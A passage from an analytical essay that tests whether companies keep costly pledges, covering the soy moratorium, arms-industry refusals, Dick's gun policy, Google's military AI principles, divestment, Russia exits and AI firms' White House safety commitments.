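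Losing a tax break reduces profit by the full amount of the break. A trader that earned 2% on its sales would have to turn away more than $2 billion of business a year to lose the same $45 million. The law therefore made the pledge far more expensive without changing how much soy the traders had to refuse.

In early January 2026, Mato Grosso's governor announced that the industry association Abiove and major traders were leaving the pact. The Cattle Site's *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact* (2026) called the tax change a key factor. Individual companies could have stayed and given up the tax breaks, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). By July, the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatory companies.

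The traders withdrew the pledge openly, but the timing suggests that most of them valued it less than the tax breaks. For ADM and Bunge, $45 million a year is small compared with annual sales of tens of billions of dollars.

Other pressures make it hard to say how much the pledge was worth to the traders. Brazil's antitrust agency was investigating whether they had acted as a cartel, although a Supreme Court judge had suspended that case, and farmers were suing them for about $180 million. The reward for staying in the moratorium may also have shrunk. In NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*, one critic of the moratorium said it was designed for European buyers, who now took less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports. Each trader also had to consider what its rivals would do. If only one had stayed, it would have paid more tax than its competitors,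 and farmers could have sold the soy it refused to someone else.

In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but upheld the state laws that penalised companies for joining it (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The ruling reduced the traders' legal risk but did not restore their tax breaks. Abiove welcomed it but referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

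Most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains. Rausch and colleagues doubt these will work as well, because without a shared monitoring system companies will apply different rules, and farmers can sell soy from newly cleared land to less demanding buyers. They estimate that ending the moratorium will lead to about 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of nearly half that. The conservation group WWF funded their research, and one of the researchers works for Greenpeace. Both organisations helped run the moratorium, so they had a stake in the answer.

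## What became of companies' refusals to make or sell arms?

The soy traders left their pact when a state government made it more expensive to stay. Governments matter even more to arms makers because they are often the only customers, and their orders depend on wars and budgets. A company may therefore give up a weapon when there are no orders for it, and nobody can tell how firm the refusal is unless orders return.

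### Landmine parts

In the 1990s no American company made a whole antipersonnel mine. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many others. For *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch used invoices from a court case and a database of defence contracts to identify 47 companies that had supplied mines, parts or the systems that scatter them. It asked all 47 to renounce the business. Seventeen did, 17 declined and 13 never replied in writing.

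In July 1996 Motorola became the first company to renounce involvement in antipersonnel mines, promising to do everything reasonable to avoid knowingly selling parts intended for them. A film shot in Cambodia in 1995 had shown a guerrilla opening a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside. Several smaller suppliers copied Motorola's wording. The word "knowingly" weakens the promise, because the same component can go into a pager or a mine, and a company that sells through distributors may never find out which.

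Most of these companies had little to lose. Human Rights Watch concluded that mines did not seem to provide a significant part of any American company's income. S W Electronics, which renounced them, had won a $378,000 contract in 1994. Hughes Aircraft had won about $59 million from 1987 to 1993, but had left the business before it made its promise. The biggest contractor, Alliant Techsystems, declined to renounce mines. It and its subsidiary Accudyne had won about $486 million from 1985 to 1995, or $44 million a year. That total includes antitank mines, which the promise didn't cover.

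Some companies refused to renounce landmines even though they apparently had little business to lose. General Electric declined, though its known landmine contracts with the Pentagon came to $667,000 over four years and its yearly sales were $79 billion. Raytheon had already sold the business that once supplied mine parts, but told the campaigners that it did not generally renounce lines of business formally. AAI wrote that it had no intention of making mines, then asked the campaigners not to list it among the companies that had renounced mines. These companies seem to have thought that the promise itself would hurt their business. They may have worried about annoying the Pentagon, which bought much else from them, or about inviting demands to renounce other products.

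At least one small supplier, Plastic Products in Minnesota, did more than sign a letter. It said it was telling Accudyne that it would stop moulding mine parts and send back the tooling. But the market was about to disappear. The Pentagon's last mine contracts ended in late 1996, within months of most of the promises, and it had no plans to buy more mines before 2005.

Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, a follow-up from 2000, found that American production had not resumed. One more company had renounced mines by then, and 23 still had not. Those 23 also made no antipersonnel mines in the United States in those years, because nobody ordered any, so the pledging companies' lack of production is no evidence that their pledges changed anything.

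Orders for antipersonnel mines could return. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 12 countries as developing, producing or acquiring them, and the United States is not among the 12. But in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for a policy allowing wider use of the mines, according to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Motorola has spun off its chip divisions since making its promise, so other companies would have to decide whether the promise still applies to the parts that prompted it.

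### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people decades later. A 2008 treaty bans these weapons, but the United States, South Korea and Singapore never joined, so companies there could legally keep making them.

Some investors refused to hold shares in those companies. The best known is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil money and takes advice from a Council on Ethics. The council's *Cluster munitions* records that it recommended excluding the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha in 2007 and the American manufacturer Textron in 2008. Textron took eight years to leave the business, and Hanwha took thirteen.

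Textron announced on 30 August 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs. Abramson and Jensen report in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* that the company blamed "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting the American government to approve sales. The United States had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* notes, so Textron depended on foreign buyers. In May 2016, after researchers found that the Saudi-led coalition had used Textron's weapons in Yemen, the American government blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia.

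*Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, by the campaign group Stop Explosive Investments, argues that pressure from the financial sector probably also influenced Textron's decision. But PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, found that financial institutions still had nearly $12.5 billion invested in Textron. The timing also favours Textron's own explanation, because the Saudi decision had come three months earlier and the exclusion eight years earlier.

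Textron expected restructuring charges of $110 million to $140 million, largely because it was ending cluster bomb production, according to Defense Daily. These charges are the cost of shutting down, not forgone revenue, and a company closing an unprofitable factory would also have to pay them. Textron said the sales it could still have made were shrinking. It also filled its remaining orders. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reports that deliveries continued throughout 2017.

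ST Engineering, a Singaporean arms maker, revealed even less about what it was giving up. In November 2015 it said that it no longer designed, made or sold cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. It announced this after it had stopped, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had refused orders or no longer had buyers. Its promise also does not bind its government. Singapore remains on the Monitor's list of landmine producers because the state has not ruled out production, although no one is known to be making mines there.

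Hanwha had a stronger commercial reason to leave the cluster munitions business. In 2020 it announced that it would move the business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI), saying that investors increasingly cared about environmental and social standards (Hwang, *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*). It first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* attributes the decision to sell KDI to the harm that cluster munitions were doing to Hanwha's overseas sales.

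According to Park, in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*, Hanwha sold 78% of KDI for 7.8 billion won (about $7 million) to a company set up mainly by KDI's own staff, and the remaining shares were to go to the employees who moved. At that price the whole business, with about 220 employees, was worth 10 billion won. Selling to employees may have kept the price down, but giving up the business was a small sacrifice for a conglomerate of Hanwha's size.

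The rewards were larger. Council on Ethics (2021) recommended ending Hanwha's exclusion. The Norwegian pension investor KLP readmitted Hanwha in 2025, and KLP's *Decision to re-include companies* (2025) quotes Hanwha's statement that it "plans to never engage in the cluster-bomb business". Hanwha has also announced a contract to supply rocket launchers to Norway. It may not have needed to sell KDI to win that contract, but it was trying to sell weapons in Europe, where one deal could be worth far more than KDI, so an opportunistic company would also have sold KDI.

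The risk of exclusion by investors makes Hanwha's exit poor evidence of conscience, but it also gives the company a reason not to return. An investor that readmits a company can exclude it again, so that reason remains for as long as investors maintain the exclusion list, whoever runs Hanwha.

Hanwha kept its promise by changing who owned the business, much as a company can cut its reported emissions by selling a polluting factory, but the weapons did not disappear. Komachine, a Korean business directory, describes KDI as a specialist in scatterable munitions, and Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that researchers found evidence of new cluster munition production in South Korea.

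American demand has come back too. The Intercept (2026) revealed that the Pentagon signed a $210 million, three-year deal in September 2025 to buy new cluster shells from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, so production there resumed once a large enough order arrived. The US Army has since invited bids from companies that could make at least 30,000 of the shells a year in the United States, according to Responsible Statecraft. For the first time since 2007, American companies that left the business have a chance to sell new cluster munitions to their own government.

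### Dick's Sporting Goods

Dick's Sporting Goods, the largest sports retailer in the United States, gave up sales to willing customers. On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, chief executive Ed Stack announced that the company would stop selling assault-style rifles and would not sell guns to anyone under 21. Dick's had already removed the rifles from its main stores after an earlier school shooting, but still sold them at its Field & Stream hunting shops.

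Estimates of the lost sales vary. Dick's own figure for 2018 was about $150 million, or 1.7% of yearly revenue, according to Bloomberg News' *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Fortune (2019) put the loss at about $300 million. Stack had expected to lose a quarter of a billion dollars, and later told an interviewer that this was "pretty close", as International Business Times reports. The estimates may differ because it is hard to work out what hunters who went to a rival would otherwise have bought. Customers who came for guns also bought boots, hats and jackets, and some who had never bought a rifle there left in protest.

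Guns earned thinner margins than the rest of the stock, so even the highest estimate of lost sales might mean only $30 million to $60 million in lost profit before tax, assuming margins of 10% to 20%. That is still noticeable for a company that made about $320 million after tax that year. Stack, whose family controlled most of the votes, was also a large shareholder, so he bore part of the loss himself, unlike the hired executive with 1% of the shares in the Calder example.

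Dick's also destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles that it could have returned to the manufacturers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). This was almost purely a financial sacrifice, though it also kept those guns off the market.

Sales at Dick's established stores fell by about 3% in the 2018 financial year. Dick's also blamed weak demand for electronics and for Under Armour clothing, so the gun policy explains only part of the fall. In 2019 sales at these stores rose by nearly 4%, and by the end of that year the shares were worth about 50% more than before the gun policy was announced. The recovery shows that Dick's could afford the refusal, but doesn't prove that it paid off.

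The company then went further than it had promised. In 2018 it removed all hunting goods from 10 stores that were selling poorly, and by October 2019 it had stopped selling hunting rifles and ammunition at 125. In 2020 it announced plans to remove hunting goods from about 440 more. These later steps were at least partly ordinary business decisions, because other products could earn more from the same shelves. *International Business Times* treats the removal from the first 10 stores as separate from the response to Parkland.

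Dick's did not go back to selling assault-style rifles in 2020, even though Americans bought a record number of guns that year. But it didn't need the money, because it was selling plenty of exercise equipment to people stuck at home. The policy has continued under Lauren Hobart, who replaced Stack as chief executive in 2021, although Stack stayed on as executive chairman.

### Google and Project Maven

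In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, a programme to find people and vehicles in drone footage with machine learning. Google supplied some of the technology. When its employees found out, thousands signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

A week later it published a set of principles for AI. It promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The pledge therefore ruled out certain uses but still allowed the company to sell to the Pentagon.

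Google's cloud chief told employees that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. Internal emails that The Intercept published in 2018 show that Google's sales staff had expected the work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Even $250 million would have been less than 0.2% of the $137 billion in revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, that year. Dick's gave up a share of its sales at least nine times as large.

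In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. If it had a 10% chance of winning the full amount, withdrawing cost it an expected $100 million a year in revenue. But Microsoft won, Amazon sued and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, so Google probably lost almost nothing. In December 2022, while Google's weapons pledge was still in force, the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to share up to $9 billion of cloud work.

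Dropping Maven also helped Google by calming a revolt among engineers whom rivals were eager to hire. If Google had kept the contract, resignations could have cost it more than the contract earned, so the refusal doesn't show that the company was willing to sacrifice anything.

Critics accused Google of breaking the pledge while it was in force. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that Google employees had helped Israel's military get access to the company's AI during the war in Gaza. Google had said that its Israeli government contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Whether Google broke the pledge depends on how the military used the tools, which outsiders can't easily establish.

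On 4 February 2025, Google openly withdrew its promises about weapons and surveillance, six years and eight months after making them. It replaced them with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

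Military work followed quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December it opened an AI portal for its staff, running on Google's Gemini models. Daily users rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). ChatGPT and Grok were added to the portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, of close cooperation between the military and all four developers.

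The old pledge would have allowed much of this, since a soldier who uses Gemini to summarise a report isn't using a weapon. An agreement from April 2026 that lets the military use Gemini for classified work shows the change more clearly. According to a Kyodo report relayed in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), it covers lawful military purposes but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These terms could allow an AI system that picks targets for a human to approve, or one that monitors foreigners, even where the 2018 pledge would have forbidden it.

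Employees objected again. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026, and *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two researchers had also left by October. Google has kept the work. It also had a recent example of how refusing the Pentagon could lose a company business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their use.

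### Cost, size and the temptation to return

| Refusal | Sales given up | What happened to demand | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine parts, 1996–97 | Close to none | American orders stopped | No known breach, but little tested |
| Textron, 2016 | Unknown and shrinking | American orders returned in 2025 | No known return |
| Hanwha, 2020 | A business sold at a value of about $9 million | Production continued under KDI | Kept |
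| Dick's, 2018 | $150–300 million a year (1.7% to 3.5% of sales) | Record gun sales in 2020 | Kept |
| Google, 2018 | $9–250 million a year (under 0.2% of sales) | Military demand for AI grew | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Dick's refusal was costlier than Google's and lasted longer, as expected if costlier refusals last longer. But the landmine promises cost almost nothing and have lasted longest of all. Hanwha's was also cheap, and at six years old it is too recent to have outlasted Google's. With so few cases, the gap between Dick's and Google could easily have another explanation, such as whether a controlling owner cared about the policy.

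The other reading is that refusals last as long as the refused business stays small. This fits landmine parts, where companies had no orders that would give them a reason to go back on their refusals. It also seems to fit Google, since the military market was far bigger by 2025. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than 50 times what Google's sales staff had hoped to earn from Maven in a year.

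But most of that money was for drones and other vehicles, which Google doesn't make. If Google could win 5% of it, or $670 million a year, that would be about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, almost the same share as $250 million was in 2018. Maven itself grew roughly as Google's sales staff had predicted. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the project's main software had reached about $1.3 billion over five years, or around $255 million a year. Palantir's work differs from what Google did, but judging by that figure, Google knew fairly well in 2018 how much it might be giving up.

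So the temptation probably did not grow much relative to the company's size. Instead, giving in may have become less risky. In 2018 Google risked losing engineers it could hardly replace. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against its Israeli contract, and by 2025 it had laid off thousands. Its main rivals were also selling to the military, so engineers who objected had fewer other places to work. Google's own explanation, competition between countries, is compatible with this, and nothing it has published shows which reason mattered most.

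Dick's is the hardest case for the second reading, because its refusal lasted through the biggest gun boom on record. But even during the boom, Dick's could not easily have regained the business it had lost. "The ones that are mad at us, we've lost them," Stack told *Fortune*. Dick's had also filled the shelves with other goods, so it would have had to clear space and buy stock to win back customers who might never return. Google, by contrast, could sell the Pentagon the same Gemini models it was already selling to everyone else.

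## What do divestment and market exits show?

Dick's and Google turned down revenue from willing customers. An investor that sells its shares in an oil company gives up much less, because another investor pays the market price for them. The seller can then buy other shares, and it loses only if those earn less than the ones it sold. The sale leaves the oil company's customers and income unchanged.

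Suppose a pension fund worth $10 billion promises to exclude companies that make up 5% of its portfolio. It sells those shares for $500 million and buys others with the money. If both sets of shares return 7% a year, the pledge costs only the trading fees. If the excluded shares would have returned 9.5%, the fund gives up $12.5 million a year, or 0.125% of its value. After 20 years it would have about $38.7 billion instead of $39.6 billion.

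The gap can be much larger in a single year. If the replacement shares stay flat, the fund misses a $150 million gain when the excluded shares rise 30% and avoids a $150 million loss when they fall 30%.

### What excluding shares costs

The 2.5-point difference in that example comes from research on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension plans and other institutions sensitive to social norms held fewer of these companies' shares than mutual funds and hedge funds. After adjusting for risk, the shares returned 2.5% a year more than those of comparable companies from 1926 to 2006, according to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*.

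Avoiding fossil fuels seems to have cost investors nothing. In *Fossil Fuel Divestment and Portfolio Performance*, Trinks, Scholtens and colleagues (2018) compared portfolios with and without coal, oil and gas shares from 1927 to 2016 and found no sign that leaving them out reduced performance. Fossil-fuel shares had not outperformed others after adjusting for risk, and they added little diversification. The researchers did find larger effects over short periods and in less diversified markets, so the pledge would be riskier for a fund that invests mainly in a country with a few big oil companies.

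The cost of divesting to the seller is closely tied to the pressure it puts on the company. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) point out in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that a seller has to find a buyer, and may have to lower the price to do so. A lower price gives the buyer a higher return, which the seller forgoes. The company also gets less for any new shares it issues, so its cost of capital (the return it must offer to raise money) goes up. If shunning a company's shares doesn't raise their expected return, the seller loses nothing on average and the company's cost of capital doesn't rise.

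Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment changes the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On the pension fund's $500 million, that would be $22,000 a year. According to their explanation in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and because the shares they avoid rise and fall much like the shares they keep, so other investors need little incentive to swap one for the other. An earlier version of the calculation gave 0.35 basis points, rising to 8 with the most generous count of ethical investors, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Even 8 basis points would cost the fund only $400,000 a year.

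The historical premium on alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares is more than 500 times the 0.44 estimate. Far more investors may have avoided those shares than avoid today's targets, or the shares may have done well for reasons unrelated to being shunned, such as investors repeatedly underestimating tobacco profits. In that case, the funds that avoided the shares lost money without putting pressure on anyone.

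The campaign against apartheid South Africa is the best-known test. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how share prices responded to ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). Neither pressure from legislators and shareholders nor companies' own withdrawals had much discernible effect on the companies' value or on South African markets. The companies did too little business in South Africa for it to matter to their investors. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". Share prices don't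 measure changes in political opinion, which may have been the campaign's main effect.

So a promise to divest is usually weak evidence about the investor who makes it. The expected cost is small, and a pension fund's members bear it, though its trustees get the praise. A university facing angry students might divest even if its trustees didn't care about the cause. The pledge is also easy to reverse. The fund can buy the shares back the next day at the market price, whereas Dick's would have had to win back its lost customers. The investor's motive matters less if enough others make the same promise, as when exclusion lists gave Hanwha a reason to leave the cluster munitions business.

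### Counting the companies that left Russia

Like Dick's, a company that leaves a country gives up customers. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hundreds of companies announced within weeks that they would leave Russia or suspend operations there. The announcements were similar, but keeping them cost some companies far more than others. Pajuste and Toniolo (2022), in *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine*, examined 718 large American and European companies, which earned on average 1.56% of their revenue in Russia. The packaging company Mondi earned 16.7% of its revenue there, and Raiffeisen Bank 16.4%.

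Estimates of how many companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine vary widely. Within days of the invasion, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, began publishing a list to push every company to leave. It graded companies from A for a clean break to F for "digging in", with suspensions and partial cutbacks in between. By early 2023 the Yale team was reporting that over 1,000 companies had curtailed their operations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies*.

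Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, counted only confirmed divestments. Of the 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that had subsidiaries in Russia, 120 had divested at least one by late November 2022 (The Moscow Times, 2023). Under other reasonable assumptions, Evenett and Pisani got rates from 5% to 13%.

The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) keeps a larger database that separates announcements from completed exits. It lists a company as "exited" once official registers or company disclosures show that it has sold or liquidated all or part of its business. The figures for July 2026 come from KSE Institute's *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026).

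| Count | What counts as leaving | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, early 2023 | Curtailing operations in Russia | Companies on its list | Over 1,000 |
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | Divesting at least one subsidiary | 1,404 companies | 120 (8.5%) |
| KSE, July 2026 | Announcing withdrawal or suspending operations, but not yet exiting | 4,300 companies and organisations | 1,373 (32%) |
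| KSE, July 2026 | Completing a sale or liquidation | 4,300 companies and organisations | 565 (13%) |
| KSE, July 2026 | Completing a sale or liquidation | $320 billion of revenue in Russia in 2021 | $115 billion (36%) |

Yale mostly measured something different from Evenett and Pisani. If a retailer had shut its shops but still owned them, Yale would count it as having left, but Evenett and Pisani would not. Selling a company can also take months or years, and Evenett and Pisani's count stopped nine months after the invasion.

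KSE's own 13% is misleadingly low because its 4,300 entries include sports bodies, film distributors and exporters that never had a Russian office and so had nothing to sell. KSE prefers to measure exits against the roughly 1,650 corporate groups with known Russian revenue, and the 565 that exited are 34% of those. They had a similar share of revenue, 36%, so companies of all sizes seem to have left.

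Not all these exits were sacrifices for Ukraine. Sanctions made some businesses impossible to run, and foreign companies leave Russia every year for ordinary reasons. Knorre, Kuchakov and Skougarevskiy, in *Stakeholder activism and foreign firm exit from Russia in 2022*, estimate that appearing on the Yale list raised a Western company's chance of exit by 12.7 percentage points, roughly doubling the pre-war rate. That implies that about 12% of these companies would have left anyway.

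Exits have since slowed sharply. There were 80 in 2025, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *80 companies left the Russian market in 2025* (2026), and only 18 in the first half of 2026, including Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Airbus.

### Did companies with more to lose leave more slowly?

If the cost of a pledge affects whether companies make and keep it, companies that earned more in Russia should have been slower to leave. Most of the evidence supports this, though not all of it is strong.

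Pajuste and Toniolo looked at 27 companies that had announced a withdrawal or suspension by 1 March 2022. On average, these companies earned 1.29% of their revenue in Russia, compared with 1.57% for the rest. They concluded that only companies with very little at stake could move so fast, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also note that only one of the 15 most exposed companies, the Finnish fuel producer Neste, was among the 27. But if exposure made no difference, the expected number would be only about 0.5. Exposure also did not predict which companies had announced by late April that they were leaving.

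Public anger was a much better predictor. Companies facing a widely shared boycott campaign on Twitter were about 34 percentage points more likely to announce they were leaving than others of similar size, industry and exposure. The Japanese clothing chain Uniqlo defended staying by saying that clothes are a necessity, then closed its shops three days later, after a boycott campaign.

Other researchers did find that exposure mattered. Balyuk and Fedyk (2023), in *Divesting under Pressure*, found that American companies with a larger share of their operations in Russia were more likely to remain. Patel and Richter (2025), in *Self-interest over ethics*, found that more exposed companies took longer to leave. *Drivers of Corporate Social Responsibility*, which used KSE's data on 1,158 listed companies, found that those with more Russian revenue were less likely to exit fully. Sarkodie and colleagues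 found instead that companies with higher sales in Russia were more likely to divest. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a very large company can sell a lot in Russia without depending on those sales.

The companies that left early also seem to have given up less profit than their size suggests. In Evenett and Pisani's count, these companies employed 15.3% of the workers at all the Western companies studied but earned only 6.5% of the profits, according to The Moscow Times. Their profit per worker was therefore about two-fifths of that at the companies that stayed.

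Some companies that left slowly may have cared as much as those that left quickly. Large businesses are harder to sell, and Russia made selling them expensive. At one stage a seller needed government approval, had to accept a 50% discount and paid a 10% exit tax, according to The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*. If the tax applied to the sale price, the owner of a business valued at $100 million would have kept $45 million. A company with only a sales office and ten staff could close the office. The more exposed companies had both a stronger incentive to stay and higher exit costs, and the studies can't easily separate the two.

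### What leaving cost

Assuming that a company would have kept earning what it earned in Russia in 2021 probably overstates the revenue it gave up by leaving. Foreign companies' combined revenue in Russia fell from about $320 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025, partly because some of them had left. The income of those still there fell by 41% in 2025, according to Kyiv School of Economics' *565 international companies have fully exited Russia* (2026).

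Some companies that stayed in Russia lost their businesses there anyway. The Danish insulation maker Rockwool, which had earned 15.2% of its revenue in Russia, said in November 2022 that it didn't see how handing over a healthy business would shorten the war. Prusac, in *A responsible exit from Russia has a deadline*, contrasts this statement with the presidential decree that led to the seizure of Rockwool's Russian assets a little over three years later. If Rockwool had left in 2022, outsiders would have credited it with giving up 15% of its revenue indefinitely, although it would have given up only about three years of that revenue.

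Companies may also have gained by leaving. The Yale team's *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) argues that write-downs and lost sales overstate the cost of leaving because they leave out the damage to the reputations of companies that stay. It found that the shares of companies that left did better than those of companies that stayed. Pajuste and Toniolo cite another paper that found the reverse, and the Yale team had a stake in the answer because it was campaigning for exits.

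Balyuk and Fedyk's results suggest that much of the reward for exiting came with the announcement. American companies' shares tended to fall in the days before they announced an exit and stop falling on the day of the announcement. The shares might have stopped falling anyway, but if the announcement ended the decline, an opportunistic company could get most of the reward before selling anything and then delay the sale.

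### Leaving with a way back

Many announcements left companies room to continue some Russian business or return to it later. Some companies suspended their business but kept paying their Russian staff, which, as Pajuste and Toniolo note, kept open the option to return. PepsiCo stopped selling Pepsi-Cola but continued to sell milk, baby food and potato chips. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase announced that they were withdrawing, then continued to trade Russian companies' bonds until the American government clarified that sanctions prohibited buying them.

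Even a promise to leave completely could remain unfulfilled for years. BP, Shell and Equinor announced full exits within days of the invasion, while TotalEnergies promised less. Roberti (2026), in *Between Signal and Execution*, found that three years later only one of the four had left Russia. A promise to leave with no deadline is hard to classify as kept or broken, particularly when the company needs the Russian government's permission to sell.

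Companies that complete a sale can also keep the option to return. When Renault sold its Russian business to a state-backed buyer for one rouble in May 2022, it kept the right to buy back its stake in the carmaker AvtoVAZ within six years. McDonald's sold its restaurants in Russia to a Russian licensee and kept the right to buy them back within 15 years.

Suppose Calder has a Russian subsidiary that was worth $80 million before the war. One buyer offers $10 million. Another offers $1 million plus the right to buy the business back for $1 million at any time within six years. If Calder sees a 20% chance that it will be able to return in that time and the business will again be worth $80 million, the right is worth about $16 million, ignoring the delay. That makes the second offer worth about $17 million, so Calder does better by taking it. A newspaper would probably report the $1 million sale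 as the greater sacrifice, but a company sure that it would never return would have taken the $10 million.

Such an option lets Calder get its subsidiary back by returning to Russia, whereas Calder has to keep its promise to get back the deposit it left with a trustee, as described earlier. Still, a buy-back option isn't proof of bad faith. A company may have promised to stay out only while the war continues, and when hardly anyone is allowed to buy, an option may be the only thing of value the buyer can offer.

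An owner that sells to local managers could return more easily than one that closes the business, even without a written option to buy it back, because the managers know the former owner, use the same suppliers and keep the staff together. Kyiv School of Economics' *What are the financial results of foreign business in Russia in 2023* (2024) describes some sales as "opaque exits" and cites the French home-improvement chain Leroy Merlin, which it says continued to operate in Russia through a formal sale of assets. Ownership registers show the new owner but not any private agreement between buyer and seller, so a count of completed exits may include some that are easy to undo.

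Companies that left Russia have had little reason to return. In February 2025, when Russian state media were full of rumours that Western brands were coming back, President Putin told his government to prepare for them but to give Russian businesses "certain advantages". Elina Rybakova, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, predicted "no big return", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Once bitten, twice shy* (2025). With profits falling and the government seizing foreign companies' assets, even an opportunist might stay away. Companies will face a harder test if the war ends and sanctions lift before their buy-back options expire.

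## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

Companies that left Russia lost existing customers, whereas AI companies lost none when they made most of their safety commitments. Any larger cost would come later.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. None of these commitments required the companies to turn away customers, though careful testing could delay a launch.

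### What company documents can show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched each company's published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for every item the documents showed it had met. The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

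A company may have missed a point because it did nothing, or because it did the work and didn't publish it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If 12 of the 16 companies restricted their staff's access to their models but only three said so publicly, the score for that item would be 19% instead of 75%.

Some companies also earned points without doing much. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

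Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and journalism, so undisclosed conduct could not lower a company's score. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of the GPT-4o model in a week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

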